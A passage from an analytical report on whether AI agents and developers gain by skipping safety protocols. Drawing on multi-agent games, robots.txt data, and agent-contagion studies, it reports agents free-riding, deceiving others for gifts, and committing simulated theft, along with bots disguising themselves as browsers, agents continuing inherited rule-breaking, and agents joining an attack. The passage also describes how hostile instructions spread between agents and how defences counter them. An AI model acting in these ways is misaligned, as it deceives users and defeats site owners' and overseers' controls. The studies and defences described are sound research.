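The agents in these contests compete for a fixed number of customers, so every extra win for the trained agent is a loss for its rival. If the rival undergoes the same training, both should return to about 50%, and buyers face more false claims than before. The payoffs resemble those in the ten-developer market, where all of an abstainer's gain from switching came from the other developers' shares. However, with only two agents per contest, the experiment cannot show how the advantage changes as more sellers adopt the training.

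### Agents that choose whether to cooperate

When agents can choose, some free-ride and others rarely do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put seven copies of the same model into each token game. Every round, each copy first chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider if it contributed 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens.

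| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o3-mini at medium effort, never free-rode, so the study's title is too broad in describing such models as free-riders. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. All of the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

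Despite free-riding, copies of o1-mini earned an average of 39.8 tokens per round, compared with 46.8 for copies of Llama. If all seven agents had contributed nothing and nobody had used rewards or punishments, each would have earned 40. These averages compare one population with another, so free-riders may still have earned more than contributors within each group. Measuring that would require putting o1-mini copies with different instructions into the same game, or publishing the payoffs of high and low contributors separately.

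Mixing models in one population shows that an agent's compliance may also depend on the agents around it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days. The agents had to maintain their energy to survive and could vote on laws. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table gives the share of agents' actions that were thefts, assaults or arson.

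| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adjusted to the norms around them. The evidence that rule-breakers led rule-keepers to break rules is weak, since the increase for Claude is 3 violations in 8,168 actions. Grok improved much more in the mixed town, but the all-Grok town died out within four days, so its rate covers a shorter and more desperate period.

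Individual agents also varied widely. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, and the third committed 3. The published figures come from one representative run of each town, and one run is too few to separate the influence of neighbours from the effects of luck and the agents' different roles.

Akkil and colleagues did not compare the resources or survival of rule-breakers and rule-keepers, so it is unknown whether the rule-breakers benefited. Only three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Across the towns, agents that obeyed the rules more did not consistently survive more often. All ten agents survived in both the peaceful Claude town and the violent Gemini town, while the GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules and all died.

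Agents that kept one rule sometimes broke another. The Claude town had no theft, violence or arson, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and needed a gift to survive when it still had some. This resembles free-riding because the appeal works only if other agents are willing to help. An experimenter who classed the Claude agents as compliers because they never stole would have missed this deception.

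### Where abstaining pays and what remains to be tested

The experiments suggest that abstaining is most profitable when compliers cannot withhold the benefit and the abstainer can hide its behavior. The apple game with messages met both conditions. Abstainers lost money on average when a partner could stop cooperating, or when removals cost more than harmful posts earned. The shopping marketplace resembles the apple game if buyers trust the whole board and cannot tell which agents check their claims. With frequent spot checks and penalties, it would be closer to MemeEconomy.

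There is much less evidence on how the lead changes with the share of compliers. Of these experiments, only the apple game gives payoffs for both kinds of agent at more than one share, and it covers just two. The lead seems to grow with compliance, but two points are too few to tell whether it grows steadily, jumps at some threshold or falls again near full compliance.

No experiment has yet varied the share of compliers in small steps with current frontier models. Such an experiment could place 20 agents built on one model in a marketplace and vary the number of compliers from 0 to 20, measuring payoffs in steps of five percentage points. Running 30 seeds for each of the 21 settings would take 630 runs. Repeating the experiment with abstainers that admit to skipping the checks and with abstainers that deny it would show how much of their lead over compliers depends on deception. Further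 runs at several penalty rates could find the rate at which abstaining no longer gives higher payoffs than complying, and whether that rate rises as more agents comply.

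## Checking who complies among web agents and AI developers

Researchers can decide which agents comply in an experiment, but elsewhere they must estimate the share of compliers from records left by agents and companies. These records seldom show what agents or companies gained by not complying. Two kinds are detailed enough to attempt an estimate: the logs of websites that ask AI agents to stay off certain pages, and the public promises of AI developers.

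### How robots.txt works

A robots.txt file is a short text file that a website's owner puts at the site's root address. Each entry names a bot and lists the pages that bot may or may not load, and an entry marked with an asterisk covers every bot without its own entry. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is not legally binding. The file also does not stop a server from delivering a disallowed page to a bot that requests it.

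The convention is more about consent than safety. But it works like a voluntary safety protocol in that those who comply give up access to the closed pages, and server logs can be used to count some violations.

AI companies use different bots for different jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training material, OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User is a fetcher, a bot that loads pages in response to a user's request.

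### TollBit's count of bypassed rules

The company TollBit monitors bots for publishers and regularly reports how often AI bots load pages that robots.txt closes to them.

| Period | Reported rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by AI bots |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% | Requests by AI bots |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% | Page loads by AI bots, against explicit rules |
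| First half of 2026 | About 15% | Accounts differ |

The first two figures come from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025). The third comes from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, which also gave a rate of 42% for ChatGPT-User.

According to PPC Land (2026), the figure for 2026 is the share of AI fetchers that reached closed pages on European sites. Darth Sahara's report for the Russian site iXBT, *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (2026), describes it as a share of AI bots' requests to European and North American sites together. The figure does not show that bots became better behaved. The two accounts also differ on ChatGPT-User: one reports that it loaded closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it, and the other gives a rate of 54% of recorded cases.

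TollBit has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells publishers a paywall for bots, and a publisher that trusts robots.txt has less reason to buy one. It also counts every request for a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator has promised to obey the file. Some of those requests may come from impostors using a well-known bot's name.

*The Agentic Web Index*, from another vendor, Known Agents, gives a quite different figure, with bots following robots.txt 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. This figure covers all bots, and only 28% of the bot traffic is related to AI. But if the rate is a share of all bot traffic, then even if AI bots committed every violation, they would be breaking the rules only about 5% of the time. Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files, so unlike the other vendor, it has an interest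 in reporting high compliance.

### Why 30% bypassing does not mean 70% compliance

A bot that stays away from a closed page leaves no entry in the log. TollBit's rate is therefore the number of violations divided by the number of requests bots made, which leaves out the requests they skipped because a page was closed.

Suppose sites close a share d of the pages that AI users want, and compliers serve a share x of that demand. Compliers skip the closed pages, while abstainers load everything. The share of requests that break the rules is then:

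d(1 − x) / (1 − dx)

Solving this for x gives the share of compliers behind each of TollBit's first three rates:

| Reported rate | x if sites close 30% of wanted pages | x if they close 40% | x if they close 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 13.26% | 64% | 77% | 85% |
| 30% | 0% | 36% | 57% |

A rate of 30% is thus possible whether there are no compliers or they are a majority. A rising rate also doesn't prove that compliance fell. With x fixed at 36%, the rate would rise from about 3.3% to 30% if sites went from closing 5% of wanted pages to closing 40%. Such a large change is unlikely, since 52.5% of the US sites in TollBit's network already disallowed GPTBot in the second quarter of 2025, but a smaller change could still explain part of the increase.

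The rate also depends on how many requests a bot sends. In tests in autumn 2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) recorded a median of six requests per question from xAI's fetcher and one each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If a complier sends one request per question, an abstainer sends six, and both answer the same number of questions about open pages, x is 0.5 counted by questions and 0.14 counted by requests.

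### Tests that control the rule

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the robots.txt file themselves. Kim and colleagues did this on a busy site at their university, Duke. They used four versions for two weeks each: the usual file, one with a request to wait 30 seconds between page loads, one that disallowed everything outside a single folder, and one that disallowed the whole site. The two strictest versions exempted eight search-related bots.

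The researchers measured compliance with the 30-second wait as the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other rules, they measured the share of a bot's requests that went to permitted pages or to robots.txt, which is always open.

| Bot | 30-second wait | One folder only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
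| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Four of these seven AI bots obeyed the full ban, so x was 0.57 when each bot counts equally. Weighting the study's three categories of AI bot by their requests gives about 0.72. The second figure is inflated because a bot that obeys a full ban requests only the robots.txt file, so one that checks the file often counts for more.

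Average compliance across all bots fell from 62% for the 30-second wait to 31% for the single-folder rule and 26% for the full ban, and Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. But many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to, and a bot that made only one request counted as complying with the wait. Both of OpenAI's bots complied much more under the full ban than under the single-folder rule.

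Researchers can also test compliance by asking AI assistants to visit websites that are closed to AI bots, as *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) did with two sites. This reveals restraint as well as violations, because the researchers know that an assistant that never visited had been asked to. Repeating the test across all the major assistants, and weighting each by its number of users, would give a fairly direct estimate of x.

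Estimates of compliance can go out of date quickly. ChatGPT-User obeyed the full ban at Duke in early 2025. OpenAI removed its promise that the bot would comply on December 9, 2025, according to PPC Land. In tests by Chen, Canini and colleagues in the autumn of 2026, the bot never requested the robots.txt file. In the same tests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page loads. The researchers could not attribute any robots.txt requests to xAI, whose fetcher uses the names of ordinary browsers.

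*Fetch, Read, Reuse* concludes that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, which goes slightly beyond its evidence. The test sites allowed every bot on every page, so the experiment showed which bots read the file but could not test whether they would break its rules. A bot that never reads the file could obey it only if another of the company's systems passed the rules to it.

### Pages that a user asked for

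Some operators argue that robots.txt does not cover fetchers, which visit pages at a user's request. OpenAI says in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates its visits. Perplexity takes the same view of its fetcher, and Google says that such fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says that all its bots follow it, including the one that acts on users' requests.

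The formal standard gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it sets rules for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and doesn't mention visits that a user triggers. A person who opens the same page in a browser breaks no rule. But here a program reads the page, the person may never see the site or its advertisements, and a publisher that names ChatGPT-User in its file has made its wishes clear.

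An estimate of x must either decide whether the rule covers fetchers or give a figure for each reading. If the rule covers them, ChatGPT-User failed to comply wherever it loaded a page closed to it in 2026. If it doesn't, the estimate should exclude those loads from both the violations and the total, and count only training and search bots.

Even a correct count of violations can mislead when sites have written few rules. PPC Land reports that 9% of European sites in TollBit's data disallowed Anthropic's fetcher, compared with 26% in North America. A bot that few sites name in their rules has few chances to break one, so a low count may only mean that publishers have not heard of it.

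### What an abstainer can read that a complier can't

The best evidence on what an agent gains by not complying concerns access to pages. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared how 4,705 popular sites treated the same program under different names in October 2026. About 7% of the sites disallowed fetchers in robots.txt, and 62% of those delivered their pages to a disallowed fetcher anyway. On about 4% of all the sites, a fetcher that ignores robots.txt could therefore read pages that a complying one has to skip. The figure is probably higher among news publishers, which have more reason to restrict access.

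The study also shows a complier giving up pages. The researchers asked Anthropic's fetcher to load 180 pages whose sites had refused a program falsely claiming to be that fetcher. It obtained 77% of them. It declined to load another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%. This fetcher therefore lost more pages by honouring opt-outs than by being blocked, although the sample can't represent the whole web because the pages were chosen for having refused an impostor.

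Refusing an agent a page affects the answer it gives. The researchers gave six AI models either the page that a browser received or the refusal notice that an agent received, and had another model judge whether a user would come away with materially different information. The share of pages where the information differed was 83 to 100 percentage points higher with refusals than with ordinary variation between two visits. But each model had only that one page. An assistant that can search the web may find the same facts on another site, so the real loss is likely to be smaller.

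These studies don't show that abstaining is profitable, because they didn't measure whether better access wins users or revenue. The change in OpenAI's documentation could allow a test. If ChatGPT-User's behaviour changed at about the same time, a researcher could compare the quality of ChatGPT's answers and its number of users before and after, using Anthropic's assistant as a control. The effect would be hard to isolate because new models and features arrive so often, but answers to questions about pages that robots.txt closes should improve more than answers about open pages.

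### When blocking hits compliers too

Site owners who don't trust bots to obey robots.txt can set their servers to refuse them. They often leave this to a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that delivers pages for them. TollBit recorded a 336% rise in sites blocking or redirecting AI bots over the year to mid-2025.

These blocks often hit agents that have broken no rule. Chen, Chen and Karray found that between 18% and 28% of popular sites refused a program when it gave an AI bot's name but served it when it gave a browser's name. In 88% of the cases where sites refused fetchers, the site's robots.txt file did not disallow the bot, so obeying the file would not have prevented the refusal.

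Sites do much of this blocking to stop impostors. Anthropic's fetcher gets through more often because it sends requests from internet addresses that the company has published, which a site can check. An honest operator without published addresses, such as a small company or a developer using free software, can't prove its identity this way. Any operator could do so by signing its requests cryptographically, if sites agreed to accept the signatures.

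Newer rules block even agents whose identity is certain. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked fetchers and training bots on pages with advertisements for websites that newly join its network. It categorizes bots by what they do on those pages, so it blocks a fetcher that follows robots.txt along with one that ignores it, unless the site's owner changes the setting.

As more sites block agents, an agent that ignores robots.txt under its own name loses the blocked pages just as compliers do, so its lead in access shrinks. An agent that poses as a browser keeps many of those pages, and its lead grows. If an operator can't prove its identity, hiding the agent's name gives the agent access to another 18 to 28 of every 100 popular sites, several times as many as ignoring robots.txt does. A disguised agent also drops out of statistics on named bots, so measured compliance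 could improve while real compliance gets worse.

Abstainers probably contributed to the blocking that compliers face, but publishers had other reasons to block, including the cost of serving bots and the loss of human readers to AI summaries. Blocking can hurt publishers too. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

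### Grading developers' promises

Developers' voluntary commitments are harder to check, because most of what they promise happens inside the company. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all sixteen on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was just over 50%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

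If any score above zero counts as compliance, 5 of the 16 companies complied on protecting model weights, so x was 0.31. But a company that protects its weights well and doesn't disclose it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, so the grades are better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how safely they work.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with such a framework, including some not among the original sixteen. Outsiders can easily verify that a framework exists, but they usually can't verify that the company follows it unless they can inspect its tests and safeguards.

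### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some frameworks allow a developer to do less if its rivals do less, which makes compliance harder to define. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

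Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 contained a similar provision. The rationale was that if a rival had already created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them.

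A developer that uses such a clause keeps its written promise but no longer follows the original safeguard. Anyone estimating x should therefore record the safeguards in force separately from adherence to the framework. Otherwise every company could be counted as complying while safeguards weakened across the industry. The clauses are evidence that developers expect one-sided compliance to hurt them or do little good, but they don't show how much an abstainer would gain.

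### The Paris Call and the dispute over pacing

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

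A list of signatories is a poor guide to who complies. Google may test its models as thoroughly as companies that signed, and a signatory can decide that outside testing of a particular model is not appropriate. The promise to share alerts is easier to check, but only after a serious incident has become known some other way.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed replacing voluntary promises with law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading labs and government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. If only some labs waited, a lab that did not could gain up to three months on them with each such model, but how much business it would win depends on how customers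 respond to a short lead.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic would have to follow these rules, and small companies far from the frontier would not. But a company about to catch up with the leaders would face the same tests and waiting period just as it became a threat to them. The objection is therefore that established companies that comply would profit from the rule at the expense of newcomers, which could be true even if everyone complied.

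Chatbot subscribers made a related complaint on September 18, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks on safety, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

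The lawsuit is not evidence that any developer slowed down, since a developer can support a slowdown in public without carrying one out. But it does raise a possibility that complaints about abstainers leave out: developers can sometimes earn more when they all hold back, as two compliers did in Han and colleagues' race model, while customers may wait longer or pay more for products.

For developers, there is not even an equivalent of the access figures for web agents. OpenAI had the best grade on the White House commitments and the most widely used chatbot, but a large company can more easily afford to test its models and document its work, so this doesn't show that complying benefits a developer. Better evidence would come from a change with a known date, such as a developer announcing that it had lowered a safeguard under a clause about rivals. Researchers could then see whether its releases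 sped up and it took customers from competitors that had kept their safeguards.

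## Deciding whether a safety protocol behaves like distancing

Where nobody has measured what abstainers earn, seven questions about a protocol can help predict whether their lead will behave as it does with distancing:

1. Does the protocol protect the agent that follows it, others, or both?
2. Do a few agents carry most of the hazard?
3. Does an abstainer's own risk fall as others comply?
4. Does an abstainer's gain come out of compliers' pockets?
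5. Can others recognise an abstainer and exclude it?
6. Does abstaining lead others to abstain?
7. Do the agents decide independently, or does one operator run many copies?

### What the answers do to the lead

Distancing usually protects both the person who does it and the people nearby, so someone who abstains avoids the burden but loses some protection. If a protocol protects only others, an abstainer avoids the burden without losing any protection. If it protects only the agent following it, as a bicycle helmet does, abstaining benefits the agent only when the burden outweighs the protection.

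One walker carried all the hazard in the pedestrian simulation, but the hazard from an AI agent can depend on how many others read its messages. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) estimates how many agents one compromised agent will infect by multiplying its number of readers by the chance that a reader obeys the hostile message and passes it on. If that chance is 5%, an agent with 100 readers infects five others on average, and an agent with four readers infects 0.2. An outbreak is likely to keep growing only if the average is above one. *Higher-order adaptive behaviors outperform pairwise strategies in mitigating contagion dynamics* (2026) notes that protecting the best-connected members of a network limits an epidemic because they otherwise act as a reservoir of infection. Once the best-connected agents comply with a safety protocol, an agent elsewhere in the network loses little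 protection by abstaining, and its lead approaches everything it saves by not complying.

When anyone might be infectious, a person who ignores distancing becomes safer as others adopt it, so their lead rises. But some hazards reach each agent separately. If fraudsters send fake invoices to every purchasing agent, checking invoices protects an agent equally well however many others do it, and the lead stays constant. If the fraudsters concentrate on agents that don't check, skipping the check becomes more dangerous as more agents adopt it, and the lead falls.

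Ordinary walkers may save some time because distancers step around them, but walkers don't compete for customers. When an agent that complies with a safety protocol loses sales to abstainers, their advantage over it can exceed the cost they saved by not complying, especially when few abstainers share those sales.

In social distancing, people can see who walks too close but can rarely remove that person from the crowd. If compliers or a platform can refuse to deal with abstainers, the abstainers' lead tends to shrink as adoption grows, as it did with the marketplace badge. Refusal fails when abstainers can disguise themselves, like bots that ignore robots.txt and pose as browsers. Compliers can also be worse off if abstainers can recognize them and exploit them.

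The simulated walkers never changed their behaviour because someone else stopped distancing. If agents stop complying when others do, an abstainer will gain less than a calculation with a fixed share of compliers predicts. In the linear game with ten agents, where a check costs 10 and brings 3 to every agent, each agent earns 20 under full compliance. The first to leave earns 27 if the others keep complying, 21 if two follow it, and 18 if three follow, which is less than it earned by complying.

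Each walker also decides alone, whereas an operator may decide for many agents and will count the effect on all of them. In the same game, an operator with one agent saves 10 by dropping the check and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. An operator with four agents would save 10 by dropping one check but lose 3 on each agent, or 12 in total, so it has a selfish reason to comply.

Agents with separate operators may still act alike if they share a model. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents built on GPT-5.4 mini choose between two roads each day. A daily message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers might switch to it. About 96% of the agents then used the same road. Their trips averaged 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching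 alone.

In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The people broke no safety rule, but the result shows that a minority can gain a lot when everyone else behaves the same way. A protocol that makes thousands of copies of an AI wait for the same moment or avoid the same resource could give a similar advantage to those that don't follow it.

### Five protocols compared

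The table applies the checks to five protocols. The entries for refusals, testing and incident sharing are inferences from how the protocols work, not measurements.

| Check | Resisting hostile instructions | Refusing harmful requests | Testing before release | Sharing incidents | Keeping safe gaps between vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Both | Mostly others | Both | Mostly others | Both |
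| A few carry most of the hazard | Often | Yes, the most capable models | Yes, the most capable models | Probably | No |
| Abstainer's risk falls as others comply | Yes | Little | Only for shared disasters | Yes | Yes |
| Gain comes from compliers | Little | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Others can exclude abstainers | Sometimes | Rarely | With difficulty | Yes | Rarely |
| Abstaining spreads | Possibly, by contact | Possibly, through competition | Possibly, through competition | Possibly | Unclear |
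| Agents decide independently | Often not | A few developers decide | A few developers decide | A few developers decide | Drivers do, automated cars don't |
| Likely lead as x rises | Rises | Rises steeply | Rises in a crowded market | Constant, or falls if only members get reports | Could rise or fall |

Refusing harmful requests can differ sharply from distancing. Suppose users send 100 harmful requests a day, spread evenly across ten AI services, and anyone who is refused tries the others until one agrees. If five services refuse, the other five handle 20 requests each. If nine refuse, the tenth handles all 100, ten times its original number, and the other nine have prevented no harm. Some real users would give up, so refusals would prevent some harm even if few services refused. The extra requests might also bring lawsuits against the tenth service.

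Testing before release is closer to distancing in one respect. Only a few developers can build the most capable models, so their compliance alone could provide most of the benefit. But these developers are also each other's main rivals, and one can gain from the time another spends testing, whereas nobody gained from the time the infectious walker lost.

Incident sharing is an unusual protocol because a developer learns nothing from its own report. Suppose a developer loses 5 in staff time and embarrassment by reporting, and each report is worth 2 to every other developer. If k developers report, each gains 2(k − 1) − 5, while a developer that only reads the reports gains 2k. The reader is always 7 ahead because it avoids the loss of 5 and learns from one more report, worth 2, than each author does. If only developers that report can read the reports, a developer that doesn't report gains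 0. Its lead is then 7 − 2k, which is negative once four developers report. A member could still hide its own incidents, and the others might never find out.

### Hostile instructions that pass between agents

An agent can pick up a hostile instruction from another agent's message and pass it on, much as people pass on a disease. *Bending the Curve* (2026), which applies epidemiology to ransomware, gives a rule of thumb for this kind of spread. If an infected machine would infect R others when none are protected, it infects about R × (1 − x) when a share x of machines is protected.

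Suppose R is 4, protection works perfectly, and infected agents recover after a while but can catch the instruction again. The infection settles at the level where each infected agent infects exactly one more. At any time, the infected share of unprotected agents is then:

1 − 1/(4(1 − x))

If constant infection would cost an agent 100 a month and protection costs 30, the abstainer's lead is 30 minus 100 times that share.

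| Share of compliers | Unprotected agents infected at any time | Abstainer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | −45 |
| 0.25 | 67% | −37 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −20 |
| 0.64 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 30 |

Adoption stalls at about 64%, but the infection dies out only at 75%. If protection has any drawback, self-interested adoption always stops short of that point, because the risk of going unprotected approaches zero there. The rule of thumb assumes that every machine is equally likely to come into contact with every other. *Bending the Curve* warns that in company networks a few hubs, such as the systems that distribute software, can largely determine the outcome.

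*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a defense while varying the number of protected agents. It simulated 128 agents that chatted in random pairs and exchanged images, one of which carried an attack. The protected agents checked their own conversations for signs of the attack. When they found it, they created a harmless image that other agents picked up and passed on in place of the hostile one.

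With four protected agents, about 3% of the total, 0–3% of agents were infected in round 50, compared with 94–99% without protection. As the number of protected agents rose to 16, the peak share of infected agents fell from 100% to nearly 40%.

In Cowpox, as in the pedestrian simulation of distancing, a small minority changed the outcome for everyone. The minority in the simulation was the likely spreader, but the protected agents in Cowpox needed no special position, because the cure they created spread from agent to agent on its own. The other agents received the cure without doing any inspection themselves, which is free-riding in the full sense.

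Free-riding had limited benefits, since even with four protected agents, 84–92% of the population had caught the infection at least once by round 32. Recovering later doesn't undo the harm if one lapse is enough to leak a customer's password. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) also criticises shared cures for making agents behave more alike instead of restoring their earlier behaviour. Cowpox gives no separate infection rates for protected and unprotected agents, so its results don't show how abstainers fared compared with adopters. A single defender also controlled all the protected agents, so none of them had to weigh the benefits of protection against its drawbacks.

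Some protections may burden adopters so little that an agent gains almost nothing by abstaining. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Peigné and colleagues with seven agents running a simulated chemical research facility. One compromised agent could spread instructions that led to an explosion. Without a defence, the facility avoided an explosion 76.7% of the time. Giving every agent an invented memory of refusing a hostile instruction raised this to 83.3%, and a memory in which the agent also warned the others raised it to 90%. The agents still accepted unusual but harmless requests about 87% of the time. Since every agent received the memory, the experiment can't show how much an agent without it would have gained from the others' protection.

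Unsafe conduct may also spread without an outsider planting it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) told agents to continue unfinished work in which another agent had already started breaking rules. The four systems they tested did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of tasks with inherited work. So an agent that would almost never start breaking a rule may continue breaking it after another agent has started.

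The researchers used a modified AI model to generate the unsafe work, and they did not show a self-sustaining outbreak. They also cite an investigation into an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. It is unclear whether the agents learned of the board from one another, from shared instructions or independently.

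### Drivers and pedestrians who exploit cautious cars

Automated cars that keep safe gaps and yield to avoid collisions are compliers, and a human driver who pushes into those gaps is an abstainer. Pedestrians follow no driving protocol, but they can also take advantage of the cars' caution. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* reports an argument by Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, that pedestrians usually let cars go first because a driver may be drunk or distracted. If they know that a car will stop, they can step out in front of it whenever it has room to brake.

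According to a summary from UC Santa Cruz, pedestrians who take advantage of automated cars' caution could slow the cars down in cities, which could delay their adoption. *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, in The Drive, points out that pedestrians may wait if they can't tell which cars are automated.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a vehicle that sometimes did not yield. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts. That figure is weak evidence of who had the advantage, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and farther away after a pedestrian lost, which pushed the results towards an even split. The vehicle also moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and the study had no comparison group facing a vehicle that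 always yielded.

The three emergency stops may be more revealing. The people involved said they had deliberately tested the safety operator and would have been less aggressive without one. They apparently pushed harder because they were sure the vehicle would stop.

Road data suggest that drivers also treat automated cars differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases involving two human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres ahead of human-driven ones. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%).

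Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting the automated car's caution, or correctly judging that a car that brakes reliably needs less room. Speed may also contribute, because a faster car pulls away and so needs a smaller gap. Drivers who cut in ahead of the Waymo car were typically going about 7 km/h faster than it was, compared with about 4 km/h when the car behind had a human driver. The difference in gaps persisted when the cars behind had similar speeds, but that comparison did not control for how much faster the driver cutting in was going.

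*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models how drivers cutting in front of automated cars affect a road's capacity as the share of automated cars grows. It assumes that drivers recognise automated cars and know that they will yield. In a simulation of one such driver, the driver needed a gap of 12 metres to cut in front of an automated car and 23 metres to cut in front of a human-driven one. The road's capacity was lowest when about 45% of cars were automated, and it exceeded that of all-human traffic only above 85%. At 50%, the capacity loss was about 7% if each aggressive cut-in disturbed traffic for 20 seconds, but only about 1% if the disturbance lasted 5 seconds.

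Song did not calculate what each kind of car gains or loses, but a simple example shows why the lead may not follow the road's capacity. Suppose that whenever a human driver meets an automated car, the driver cuts in and saves 3 seconds, while the automated car loses 5. If cars meet at random, a human driver meets an automated car in a share x of encounters, and an automated car meets a human driver in a share 1 − x. The human driver's average lead per encounter, in seconds, is:

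3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 2x

The lead falls from almost 5 seconds when automated cars are rare to almost 3 when nearly all cars are automated, even though the human driver's saving rises from 0 to 3. If drivers saved more than the automated cars lost, the lead would rise. Delays farther back affect both kinds of car and leave the lead unchanged. Across the whole road, the number of cut-ins is proportional to x(1 − x), so it peaks when half the cars are automated.

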